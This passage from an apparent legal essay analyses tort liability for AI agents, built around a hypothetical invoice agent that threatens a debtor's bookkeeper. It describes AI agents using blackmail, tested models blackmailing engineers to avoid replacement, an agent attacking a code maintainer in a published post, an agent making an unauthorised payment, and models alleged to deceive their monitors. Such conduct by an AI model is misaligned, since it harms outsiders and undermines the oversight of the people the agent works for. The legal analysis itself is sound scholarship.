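A threat made to collect a debt is an easier case than the hammer. The agent threatened the bookkeeper only because she could release the payment, so the threat was an unlawful way of doing its job. Courts in many other states ask whether the employee meant, at least partly, to serve the employer, and a human collector who sent this email would meet that test. English law looks for a close connection between the wrong and the work. Unlike the invoice agent, the employee in the UK Supreme Court's 2020 Morrisons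 case was pursuing a personal vendetta, so the court held that the supermarket chain was not liable when he leaked colleagues' payroll data.

The deployer could argue that the threat came from a disposition the developer trained into the model, much as the technician's motive came from his own character. That argument would be stronger if the agent had made the threat to avoid being replaced, as models did in the published tests. If the invoice agent had blackmailed the small business's owner to stop them from cancelling the subscription, the threat would have had little to do with collecting invoices, and *Lisa M.* would be the closer precedent.

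Forbidding threats would not necessarily protect an employer either. In the English case of *Limpus v London General Omnibus Co* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct rival buses. It was still liable when a driver did so, because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. A deployer that had told its agent not to threaten anyone would therefore have a better defence to negligence than to vicarious liability.

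#### Which business would be the employer

Courts have dealt with a similar problem when one company lends a worker to another. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, whose careless driving injured someone. The hirer could tell the driver what to load but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still liable as his employer, even though the hire contract made him the hirer's servant.

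On that reasoning, the deployer looks more like the employer than the small business does, because the deployer's standing instructions determined how the agent collected, while the small business told it what to collect. The contract between the two would not settle which one counts as the employer. An operator that wrote its own detailed instructions would be in a weaker position.

Ayres and Balkin argue for objective standards on the ground that nobody should face a lighter duty for replacing a human with an AI agent. The same reason is the main one for extending vicarious liability to software. But an employer's liability has always been additional to that of a human wrongdoer, whom the victim can also sue. With an AI agent there is no such person, so a court that treated the agent like an employee would in practice be creating liability without fault for businesses that use AI. A court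 could reasonably leave that to a legislature.

### Carelessness in setting up and supervising the agent

The bookkeeper's most conventional claim is that the deployer or the small business was itself careless. In California, someone who sues an employer for careless hiring or supervision must show that the worker was unfit, that the employer knew or should have known it, and that the unfitness caused the harm. A related rule, negligent entrustment, applies to someone who hands a dangerous thing to a person likely to misuse it, such as by lending a car to a drunk friend.

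Neither rule was written for software, and negligent entrustment traditionally covers physical harm. She does not need either, because ordinary negligence already covers the careless use of a machine. The comparisons still help identify what a business should have done: choose a suitable model, limit its access, monitor it and act on warning signs.

Brinsa gives an example of how two businesses can contribute to one disclosure. A user asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The user's company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the firm that built the application has set it to send emails without confirmation. If the agent reveals private information, the user's request explains very little of what went wrong.

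#### The small business

The strongest allegation against the small business is that it gave the agent access to the whole mailbox. The agent needed invoices and recent messages about payment, not an old email about a missed meeting. Restricting the search to one folder might have taken a few minutes. The owner could also have read the agent's first emails to each client before letting it write unsupervised.

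But a reasonable small business may rely on a specialist supplier. If the deployer advertised the agent as needing no supervision, and setup required access to the full mailbox, a jury might well decide that the owner did nothing wrong. The case would be different if the deployer had offered an approval setting and the owner had switched it off to save time, or if a client had already complained about a threatening email.

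#### The deployer

More is expected of the deployer because it designed a product to pressure people. It could have tested how the agent treats a debtor's employee who refuses to pay, blocked it from using health information, and watched for complaints across all its customers.

The deployer can also spread the cost of precautions. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to build and run a filter that holds back emails mentioning someone's health. For a deployer with 100,000 subscriptions, that is $2 each, and no small business could build such a filter for that amount. In the earlier example, the expected loss from threats was $40 per subscription, so the filter would be worth its cost even if it stopped only one threat in ten.

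The deployer can usually see its agents' work as well, so the New York ruling that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligent supervision is more useful against the deployer than against the developer. The bookkeeper would have to show that the deployer had reason to expect this kind of wrong from its agent, as the bank allegedly did from its employee. She would also still face the limits on claims for distress. Her best answer to those limits is that she was a predictable victim, because the deployer built its product to press people in her position.

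### The operator of MJ Rathbun

The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh had no commercial deployer. Its operator did most of what a deployer normally does: installed OpenClaw, which is free software, chose the models and supplied the accounts. OpenClaw's developers made a general tool and had no control over this use of it. The operator is therefore a more natural defendant than the small business in the invoice case, which bought a finished service.

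Under the instrument rule, the operator published the post, so it would be no defence that the agent wrote it. Shambaugh would still have to show that the operator was at fault over the false statements. The comparison with an employee also works fairly well, because the agent's task was to contribute code and it attacked the person who had rejected its code. In California, even retaliation could be an outgrowth of that dispute, as the thrown hammer was. In states where the employee must have acted to serve the employer, it would matter whether the agent was trying to get the code accepted. The operator could be liable even without running a business, since a person can be vicariously liable for an unpaid helper.

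Negligence is the simplest claim. The operator gave the agent combative instructions and the means to publish, and told it to respond without asking. Requiring approval before it published anything about a named person would have taken almost no effort and would not have interfered with its programming work. If the operator secretly ordered the attack, the case is even easier, because the operator would be liable for a deliberate act.

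### Whether operators can carry the liability

Operators cannot see inside a model, so critics say it is unfair to hold them responsible for tendencies they cannot detect. This objection has little force against vicarious liability, because employers cannot read their employees' minds either, yet are liable for their wrongs even when they chose and supervised them well. The objection matters more in negligence, where a small business has to take only the precautions that a reasonable small business would take. But some of those precautions require no knowledge of the model. For example, PocketOS could have kept the powerful token out of the Claude agent's reach.

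Contracts can leave a small operator worse off. A deployer's standard terms may require its customers to reimburse it for claims, and a small subscriber has no power to negotiate them. Smith, Gambrell & Russell expect the *Mobley* rulings to lead to such disputes between suppliers and employers. The terms do not bind the bookkeeper, but they could make the small business pay even if the court held only the deployer liable because it was better able to prevent the threat.

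Many operators could not pay a large judgment, which leaves victims without compensation and weakens the operators' incentive to be careful. Suppose an operator owns $20,000 and faces a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $400,000 loss. The operator can lose at most $20,000, so their expected loss is $2, while the expected harm to others is $40. A $10 precaution that removes the risk is worthwhile for society but not for the operator. Home insurance may not help, because its standard liability cover is mainly for bodily injury and property damage.

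This is a serious weakness in any rule that relies on hobbyists alone. It is less serious in the invoice case, where the deployer probably has more money and may have business insurance. The weakness also gives victims a practical reason to sue the developer, even where the operator was more to blame.

Some operators are also anonymous. An American plaintiff can often begin a case against an unnamed defendant and then ask the court to order a website or payment company to identify that person. English courts can make similar orders. Many American courts first require evidence that a defamation claim has merit, to protect anonymous speakers. An operator who insists that the agent wrote the post alone has a weaker claim to that protection, because the operator is denying having said anything.

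Shambaugh could seek records from GitHub, where the agent had an account, and from the companies whose models it used. Each might have only some of the information, though a single billing address could be enough to identify the operator. Time is short, because some states, including California, allow only one year to sue for defamation. If an operator runs a downloaded model on a home computer and opens every account under a false name, there may be no company that can identify them.

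## The views that liability should be shared, or should not depend on fault

Each of the three companies in the invoice case could have prevented the threat. American courts already divide liability for one injury among several defendants, and some scholars have proposed ways to do this when an AI agent causes the harm. Others would impose liability without requiring proof of carelessness, because an injured person may never be able to prove who was careless.

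### Sorting cases by who planned what

In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao of Stanford University proposes that courts look at how the person and the agent divided the planning. Yao distinguishes autonomous drift, pure tool use and two forms of collaborative planning, and matches each to existing legal rules.

| Interaction | What happens | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The person controls every step | Ordinary rules on defects and warnings apply |
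| Collaborative planning, agent acts | The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | As with an independent contractor, usually not the user; the developer or deployer may be |
| Collaborative planning, agent advises | The agent recommends and the person acts | The person, for failing to check the advice, or the developer, if the product hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent replaces the person's goal with another | The developer, under strict product liability |

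One of Yao's cases, which The New York Times reported in March 2026, illustrates the second row. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman never authorised the payment, but it was a means to the goal he had set, so Yao does not call it drift.

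To distinguish collaborative planning from drift, a court would read the agent's log and ask whether ordinary means-end reasoning led from the user's goal to the harmful step. In the invoice case, the threat counts as collaborative planning because the agent used the secret to get the invoice paid. A model that blackmails an engineer to avoid replacement is closer to drift, because no user gave it the goal of staying in service.

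Under this approach, the small business would normally escape liability because it chose the goal but not the method. Yao would instead place liability on whichever company let the agent take a high-risk step without asking anyone. High-risk steps include those that affect outsiders or have legal consequences, and a threat to a client's bookkeeper does both. The deployer chose to let the agent send emails without approval, so under this reasoning it would be mainly liable.

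The comparison with a contractor has a weakness, because software cannot be sued as a human contractor can. Yao fills this gap by likening the developer to a company that equipped a contractor with dangerous tools. Such a company is usually liable for what the contractor does with them only if the tools were defective or the company was careless, so the bookkeeper would still have to prove one or the other. The rule for drift has a similar gap. An employer is usually not liable when an employee abandons the job for private purposes, but that does not make anyone else liable, so Yao needs a separate argument that an agent is defective if nothing makes it check its course with the user.

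Yao also applies the framework to the attack on Scott Shambaugh, dividing it into stages. The operator set a lawful goal and left the means to the agent, which counts as collaborative planning. The agent moved towards drift when it responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack. Publishing the attack again raises the question of whether the operator approved it. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. Choosing an autonomous mode could increase the operator's share of the blame, but Yao would not treat permission to send replies as permission to publish false accusations.

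All of this requires good logs, and the companies most likely to be sued control them. Yao would let courts count missing or selective logs against the company that should have kept them, which would help the bookkeeper a good deal. But nobody has tested the framework against court decisions, and Yao accepts that users may start approving whatever an agent proposes out of habit.

### Evidence from the system, and levels of autonomy

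*Operational Agency* looks for human fault in how the system worked. It treats the system's goals as evidence of what its makers intended, the system's predictions as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how careful they were. It then uses a causal graph to trace the harm back to developers, companies that fine-tuned the model, deployers and users.

Suppose the deployer had tuned the invoice agent only to maximise the money it collected. The nearest example in *Operational Agency* is a system built to "maximize user engagement at all costs", which might show recklessness or negligence but not a specific intention to harm. The agent's log could also be evidence. In the 2025 tests, one model wrote that its plan could count as blackmail and then went ahead. *Operational Agency* would use such a line to show what the company should have known. That goes too far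 if the agent wrote it a second before sending the email, with nobody watching. The line is better evidence that a simple automatic check on the agent's reasoning could have stopped the threat.

A third proposal borrows from British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person in the car from liability while the car drives itself. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, sorts agents into five levels. Users are mostly liable at the lowest levels, and liability moves to the companies that built the agent as the user loses control. The invoice agent probably belongs at level 4, because it chose its own methods for pursuing a one-sentence goal but operated in one mailbox and for one purpose.

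Interface would keep users partly liable even at level 5, because people might otherwise deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. The classification is less useful for dividing liability between the bookkeeper's two main targets, because it groups everyone who built the agent as "developers".

All three proposals would reduce the small business's share, but a jury would still have to choose the percentages.

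### What the bookkeeper recovers when one defendant cannot pay

Suppose a jury finds the developer 50% at fault, the deployer 35% and the small business 15%, and the small business has no money. The bookkeeper's losses are $400,000, of which $100,000 is economic and $300,000 non-economic. How much she recovers depends on which state's law applies.

Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The developer pays $200,000 and the deployer $140,000, so she recovers $340,000 and loses the $60,000 that the small business owed. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole sum from any liable defendant. She recovers all $400,000, and the developer and deployer bear the risk that the small business can't pay.

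California used to apply joint and several liability to every kind of loss. A defendant could owe the full amount regardless of its degree of fault, according to a 1992 opinion of the state's highest court in Stanford's SCOCAL database. Voters changed this in 1986. The findings they adopted, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1431.1*, call the old doctrine "the deep pocket rule" and say that plaintiffs sued wealthy defendants with little basis for finding them at fault. A large AI developer sued over an agent's debt-collection email might make the same objection.

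The present rule, *Civil Code section 1431.2* (on Public.Law), makes each defendant liable for non-economic damages only in proportion to its fault. Defendants remain jointly responsible for economic damages, as the law firm Shouse Law explains, so the bookkeeper can collect all $100,000 of her lost wages and treatment costs from either the developer or the deployer. For her suffering, she gets $150,000 from the developer and $105,000 from the deployer but not the small business's $45,000 share, so she recovers $355,000 in all.

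Most of her loss is non-economic, so California's rule leaves her only $15,000 better off than several-only liability would. The same will often happen in other coercion cases, because coercion tends to cause more distress than medical expense.

Some states also reduce or bar a claim if the plaintiff was partly at fault. Haykel (2025) reports in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even 1% at fault recovers nothing. Such a rule could defeat the claim of a user who sues over their own agent. It matters much less to the bookkeeper, who had nothing to do with running the agent.

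#### How the companies pass the cost on

A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others. Suppose the bookkeeper collects all $400,000 from the developer in a state with full joint and several liability. The developer can then ask the deployer for its own 35% and for part of the small business's missing 15%. If the two split that missing part in proportion to their fault, 50 to 35, the final costs are:

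| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Bookkeeper's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| California's split rule | $208,824 | $146,176 | $45,000 |
| Full joint and several | $235,294 | $164,706 | $0 |

An indemnity clause can change these figures. If the deployer promised to reimburse the developer for any claim about the deployer's product, the deployer could end up paying all $400,000. The clause would not reduce what the bookkeeper can collect. If the deployer had only $150,000, she could still collect the other $250,000 from the developer under full joint and several liability.

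The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter liability, argues that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. Interface also blames unequal bargaining power for the burden on deployers. Courts often read these clauses narrowly when a company wants reimbursement for its own negligence. But where a clause holds, the developer can end up paying nothing even if a jury finds it mostly at fault, so it has less reason to retrain the model.

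#### Companies in the same product's supply chain

California's appeals courts have made strict product liability an exception to the split rule. Companies in the chain of distribution of a single defective product are jointly liable for non-economic damages as well. If a court treated the model as a component of a defective invoice agent, the developer and deployer would probably be in the same chain, but the small business would not, because it only used the product.

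The exception does not change the bookkeeper's total while both companies can pay, but it does if the deployer also cannot pay. Under the ordinary split rule, she could then collect $250,000 from the developer, covering all her economic damages and half her non-economic damages. Under the exception, the developer would also owe the deployer's $105,000, restoring her total to $355,000. Product liability could therefore be worth more to her than negligence even when she can prove both.

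The state's highest court held in 2020 that a defendant that commits an intentional tort loses the protection of the split rule entirely. If the deployer's records showed that it wanted its agent to frighten debtors, the deployer could owe the full $400,000.

### Weil's case for liability without fault

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues on economic grounds that AI developers should pay for the harm their systems cause, even when they were careful. A developer gains from releasing a powerful model, but much of the risk falls on outsiders, so the developer has too little reason to reduce it. Making the developer pay would correct this.

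Negligence law only partly encourages developers to reduce risk, as Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?*, because courts ask narrow questions about care. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that completes the usual training and tests is unlikely to be liable, even if its engineers know that the safeguards are weak. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for better safeguards or delay the release.

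Ketan Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence, and two colleagues have warned that strict liability might hinder innovation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that strict liability would discourage a release only when the expected harm outweighed the benefits. If AI also brings benefits for which developers cannot charge, governments can subsidise those directly. Weil adds that strict liability would be easier to apply, since a jury would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

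#### Punitive damages for near misses

The second part of the proposal concerns disasters so large that no company could pay for them. Ordinary damages cannot deter companies from risking such disasters, because a bankrupt company pays no more for a million deaths than for a thousand. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest something much worse could have happened.

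Weil's example involves spontaneous coercion. An AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and conceals this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 of them, at $100,000 each. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The calculation is:

punitive damages per victim = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) ÷ number of victims

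The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

In the invoice agent example, punitive damages depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the deployer's agents have threatened ten people. If the jury put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at one in a million, each would receive $100,000 in punitive damages. At one in 10,000, each would receive $10 million. Nobody can measure such a chance well enough to choose between those figures. Weil concedes the difficulty but argues that regulators face it too, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed.

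Existing law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, though Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The US Supreme Court has also said that few awards more than nine times the ordinary damages will be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times. The proposal also works only if small failures usually come before large ones. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, but with only ten they would often be too small.

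### Whether an office agent is abnormally dangerous

American courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the American Law Institute's current summary, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and is not in common use. Many courts follow an older list of six factors, which also includes whether the activity suits its location and how valuable it is to the community.

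Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that AI fits this category because its creators admit they do not know what it can do. Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed in Douglas's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, also favours strict liability for now. Lior compares the present to the early years of the car and expects the law to move towards negligence as the AI industry develops its equivalent of seat belts and airbags.

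An ordinary office agent fits the test badly. It sends emails, so the main danger is distress or lost money, not physical harm. Businesses commonly use such agents. Reasonable care also seems to reduce the danger substantially, since the best training in Anthropic's experiments removed most of the misbehaviour, and an approval step could catch much of the rest. Interface reaches a similar conclusion for agents at levels 1 to 3, but thinks strict liability might suit level 5, and level 4 if the checks on the agent are too weak.

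Weil could answer that the dangerous activity is training and releasing a powerful general-purpose model, not collecting invoices. Few companies do that, and the possible harm includes mass deaths. This is a better argument, but strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes an activity abnormally dangerous. Someone who trips over a crate of dynamite has no claim under the strict liability rule for blasting. The developer would say that a threat over an invoice has little to do with mass deaths. The bookkeeper would reply that both could come from the same failure, in which a system pursues its goal by means nobody approved.

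Dynamite also causes harm within predictable limits, as *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* points out, and AI may not. That unpredictability supports strict liability, because care works less well against unpredictable harm, but it also makes it harder to say which harms fall within the danger that justifies strict liability. A court is unlikely to impose strict liability for the invoice agent under the present test. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, presents strict liability for advanced AI as a change to the law. Even if courts adopted it, the bookkeeper would only avoid having to prove carelessness, and the limits on claims for distress might still defeat her claim.

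Other writers object to a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) describes calls for across-the-board strict liability as "a siren song", though it accepts that black-box systems make defects and negligence hard to prove. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey expect the best approach to vary by use and harm, among negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would apply strict liability to the most powerful systems only if they cause catastrophic harm, so it would not cover the bookkeeper.

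### Paying victims from a fund

A no-fault scheme would pay the bookkeeper without deciding which company was to blame. Haykel describes three American models. Twelve states have no-fault car insurance, which still lets people sue over severe injuries. A vaccine injury programme funded by the industry has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. An oil spill fund pays victims when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company.

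The oil spill model suits the invoice case best. The fund could pay the bookkeeper quickly and then pursue the developer and deployer, since it would have more money and technical help than she has. It could also pay victims when the agent's operator is anonymous or has no money. People who gave in to blackmail might be more willing to report it to a confidential fund than to sue in public, and their reports would improve the poor data on how often agents coerce people.

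The main obstacle is the lack of those data. With an average loss of $400,000, a fund would need to charge $40 per subscription if one in 10,000 led to a threat, but only 40 cents if one in a million did. Haykel warns that a levy set without good data could leave the fund short of money or overburden the industry. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might stay out to avoid subsidising the others. A company that knows the fund will pay may spend less on safety, unless the fund can recover the money from it or charge it more if it has a bad record.

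A fund would also need evidence that an agent wrote the threat on its own, since a person could blackmail someone and blame the software. It would also have to decide how much to pay for fear and humiliation. The vaccine programme caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000, which is $50,000 less than the bookkeeper's non-economic loss.

Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* proposes a federal scheme like workers' compensation, with fixed benefits and administrators instead of courts deciding claims. It would replace state tort claims for the harms it covered. Someone with a strong tort claim for $400,000 would be worse off under the scheme, but a bookkeeper in a state that allows no claim for distress without physical injury would be better off. Logue would apply the scheme only to some kinds of AI and keep tort and fiduciary rules for financial and legal AI.

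### What insurers cover

Without a fund, many victims will depend on the defendants' insurance. Insurers call cover "silent" when a policy neither includes nor excludes AI. Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent. Douglas also cites a Gallagher survey in which one in five insurance professionals said clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. Silent cover does not guarantee payment, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which claims could end in dispute.

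Insurers are also adding AI exclusions to their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that interest in these exclusions was growing. By November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) found them spreading through general liability policies and errors-and-omissions policies, which cover mistakes in professional services. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally said that insurers were excluding AI faster than they were adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence for pricing AI risk, so she has a financial interest in the subject, but the other reports describe the same trend.

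The small business would have trouble even under an older policy. General liability insurance mainly covers bodily injury, property damage and a list of specific wrongs such as defamation. In many states, a psychiatric illness without physical injury does not count as bodily injury, and the usual list does not include private threats. Cyber insurance may not help either, because nobody hacked the mailbox and the agent used access it already had. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers, after years of defining a hack, face new questions about agents.

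The deployer has a better chance of cover under an errors-and-omissions policy, since the bookkeeper's complaint is about a service the deployer provided badly. If the policy has an AI exclusion, cover would depend on the exclusion's wording. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. An exclusion of all claims "arising out of" AI would probably rule out cover for a threat that an agent wrote. The deployer might argue that the real cause was its own decision to skip human approval, but courts often read "arising out of" broadly.

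Some insurers, however, are starting to cover AI liability. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that the start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for agents that ask for approval before risky steps. If a policy paid the small business's $60,000 share, the bookkeeper would receive her full $400,000 under any of the three rules on sharing liability.

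Weil would require developers to carry insurance, with higher requirements for more dangerous models. A developer that could neither find affordable insurance nor set aside enough of its own money could not release its model. Extending the requirement to deployers and operators would do more for people harmed by office agents, but small businesses could comply only if insurers offered them policies that covered threats and psychiatric harm.

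## How precisely the harm must have been foreseeable

A negligence claim depends on what a reasonable business would have foreseen, and the answer can change with how broadly a court describes the harm. If an agent finds an old email about a missed meeting and uses it to threaten a bookkeeper, the court could describe the event as an agent harming someone in pursuit of its goal, which is a risk any AI company would expect. It might instead describe the specific threat to that bookkeeper, which no company could have expected. Lawyers call this choice a question of the level of generality. Claimants usually argue for a broad description and defendants for a narrow one.

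California describes the danger broadly in its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. The state accuses OpenAI of developing models that ignore instructions, deceive their monitors and attack outsiders' systems (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it is close to an admission that the company knew of the danger in general terms.

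### What must be foreseeable, and who decides

Foreseeability matters to three elements of negligence, and the question is different for each.

| Element | What must have been foreseeable | Who decides in an American court |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | In most states, harm to people in the claimant's position | The judge |
| Breach | The whole range of harms the conduct might cause | Usually the jury |
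| Proximate cause | The type of harm that happened | Usually the jury |

In England a judge normally decides all three, because juries are rare in civil cases.

American states differ most on duty. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) sorts their approaches into three groups. Courts in states such as Oregon in effect presume that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, and presume a duty of care but can make exceptions for reasons of policy or principle. Courts in states such as New York look closely at the facts, including the relationship between the parties and how the risk arose.

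Iowa adopted its approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, a case about a driver who crashed after the wind blew a trampoline onto the road. The trial judge had dismissed the claim without a trial, and Justice Hecht (2009) wrote the opinion that revived it. Part of the reasoning, quoted in *Iowa Supreme Court adopts duty analysis* (2009), was that judges should leave questions of fact to juries and openly state their policy reasons when they find no duty.

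The bookkeeper would gain less from Iowa's approach than the driver did, because the presumption covers conduct that creates a risk of physical harm. Iowa's courts also apply it inconsistently. Smith (2021), in *A Dereliction of Duty*, found that the Iowa Supreme Court often did not start from the presumption when it considered exceptions.

In California, the judge asks whether a general category of careless conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm at issue, without examining the details of the claimant's injury. This helps the bookkeeper, but the state's courts have also held that foreseeability alone does not create a duty to avoid causing distress.

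A judge who finds no duty can end a case before it reaches a jury. Abungu notes that Kentucky moved away from detailed factual inquiries into duty largely because its judges were dismissing too many claims this way. A developer would therefore prefer to argue at the duty stage that the threat was unforeseeable. If that fails, the developer can make the same argument to the jury.

When the jury decides breach, it can describe the foreseeable harm more broadly, because it is judging the conduct and not one particular result. Abungu borrows an example from law professor Jonathan Cardi in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally careless, because each exposes other people to the same range of dangers.

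The breach formula must therefore include everyone at risk. Suppose the deployer's agents write to two million people a year and threaten ten of them. The bookkeeper's risk is one in 200,000, and multiplying that by her $400,000 loss gives an expected loss of $2. The health-information filter described earlier costs $200,000 a year, which is far more than $2 but far less than the $4 million in expected losses across all two million people it protects.

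### The type of harm and the path to it

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard knocked a package out of a passenger's hands while helping him onto a train. The package contained fireworks, which exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing further along the platform. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that the guard's carelessness would endanger her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that liability should depend on whether the harm was too remote.

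Palsgraf lost because she was an unforeseeable victim, but the bookkeeper was a foreseeable one, at least to the deployer, which built its product to contact people who can release payments. An argument that the type of harm was unforeseeable would be a greater threat to her claim.

*The Wagon Mound* (1961), an Australian case that went to the Privy Council in London, is the leading authority for that argument. A ship leaked oil into Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding set it alight, and the fire damaged a wharf. On the evidence, a reasonable person would have expected the oil to foul the slipways but not to burn on water, so the Privy Council held that the wharf's owner could not recover for the fire. Five years later it heard a claim by the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire. This time the evidence was that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire,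 and the shipowners won.

In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), the type of harm was foreseeable but the way it happened was not. Workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned him. The House of Lords allowed his claim because a child playing with the lamps might well have been burned, even though nobody could have predicted an explosion.

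American courts often reach similar results. Abungu cites a New York case in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed someone while workers were removing the taxi. The court treated the death as foreseeable. But American courts sometimes reject claims because the chain of events that led to the harm was too strange.

Whether the extent of the harm was foreseeable matters even less. If the threat could have made an ordinary person seriously ill, the defendants would generally have to pay for all of the bookkeeper's illness, even if her medical history made it worse.

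#### The scope-of-risk test

The *Restatement (Third)* replaces the general foreseeability test for proximate cause with a more specific one. Defendants are liable only for harms resulting from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Garmisa 2021). The usual example is an adult who hands a loaded gun to a child. The adult is liable if the child shoots someone, but not if the child drops the gun on someone's foot, because the risk of dropping it is not what made handing it over careless.

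The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this test in the trampoline case. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause*, the trial judge had found it unforeseeable that parts of the trampoline would end up in the road, but the higher court thought a jury should decide. The US Supreme Court has described foreseeability and the scope of the risk as two common ways of explaining proximate cause. In a passage reproduced in H2O's *Scope of the Risk*, it adds that the proximate cause requirement excludes harm that is "mere fortuity".

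A court applying the test to the invoice agent would have to identify what the deployer did carelessly. If the deployer failed to check that its invoices asked for the right amounts, the danger was that clients would pay too much. That failure would not make the deployer liable for the bookkeeper's illness, which did not result from that danger, even though an employee checking the amounts might have noticed the threat and stopped it. If the deployer carelessly let the agent send emails about people's health without review, the danger was that it would expose or misuse private information, which includes threatening to tell an employer about someone's medical treatment.

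### Whether developers choose to make agents unpredictable

Developers may reply that they could not have foreseen the threat because nobody can see how a model reaches its decisions. Abungu argues that courts should give this excuse little weight because developers chose to build models that are hard to understand and predict.

The argument relies on the engineering idea of abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything else. An engineer who designs a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but not where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify what a model should achieve and let training determine how. They use large neural networks because these perform better than simpler systems that people can inspect. To avoid programming every decision, they also use reinforcement learning, in which a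 model tries different strategies and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

Abungu argues that developers' heavy spending on research into how models work is no defence, because this research mostly tries to repair a problem they created by putting performance first. It is also no defence that every developer builds models this way, because courts have long held that a whole industry's custom can be careless.

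The argument is less convincing about the model's inner workings than about the agent's freedom to act. Abungu's examples of more transparent systems include decision trees and fixed rules, but neither could handle a business's correspondence as a large language model can. A developer could therefore avoid opacity only by not selling a language model. Letting the agent send emails without approval, however, had an obvious alternative. In the invoice case, the deployer chose to allow this, but Abungu's proposals cover only claims against developers.

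#### Abungu's three-part reform

Abungu proposes that courts should:

- keep the existing rules where they already make foreseeability reasonably easy to prove;
- replace detailed factual inquiries into duty with a broad category of foreseeable harm;
- leave breach and proximate cause to case-by-case decisions, usually by juries.

The broad category would cover any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with human intentions) or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. In states that presume a duty, judges could make an exception only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a serious threat to national security.

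In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. Under current law in a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular scheduling error, and might win before trial. After the reform, the family would have to show only that the agent malfunctioned and that someone suffered a personal injury to get to a jury. They would still have to persuade the jury that the developer had been careless and that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

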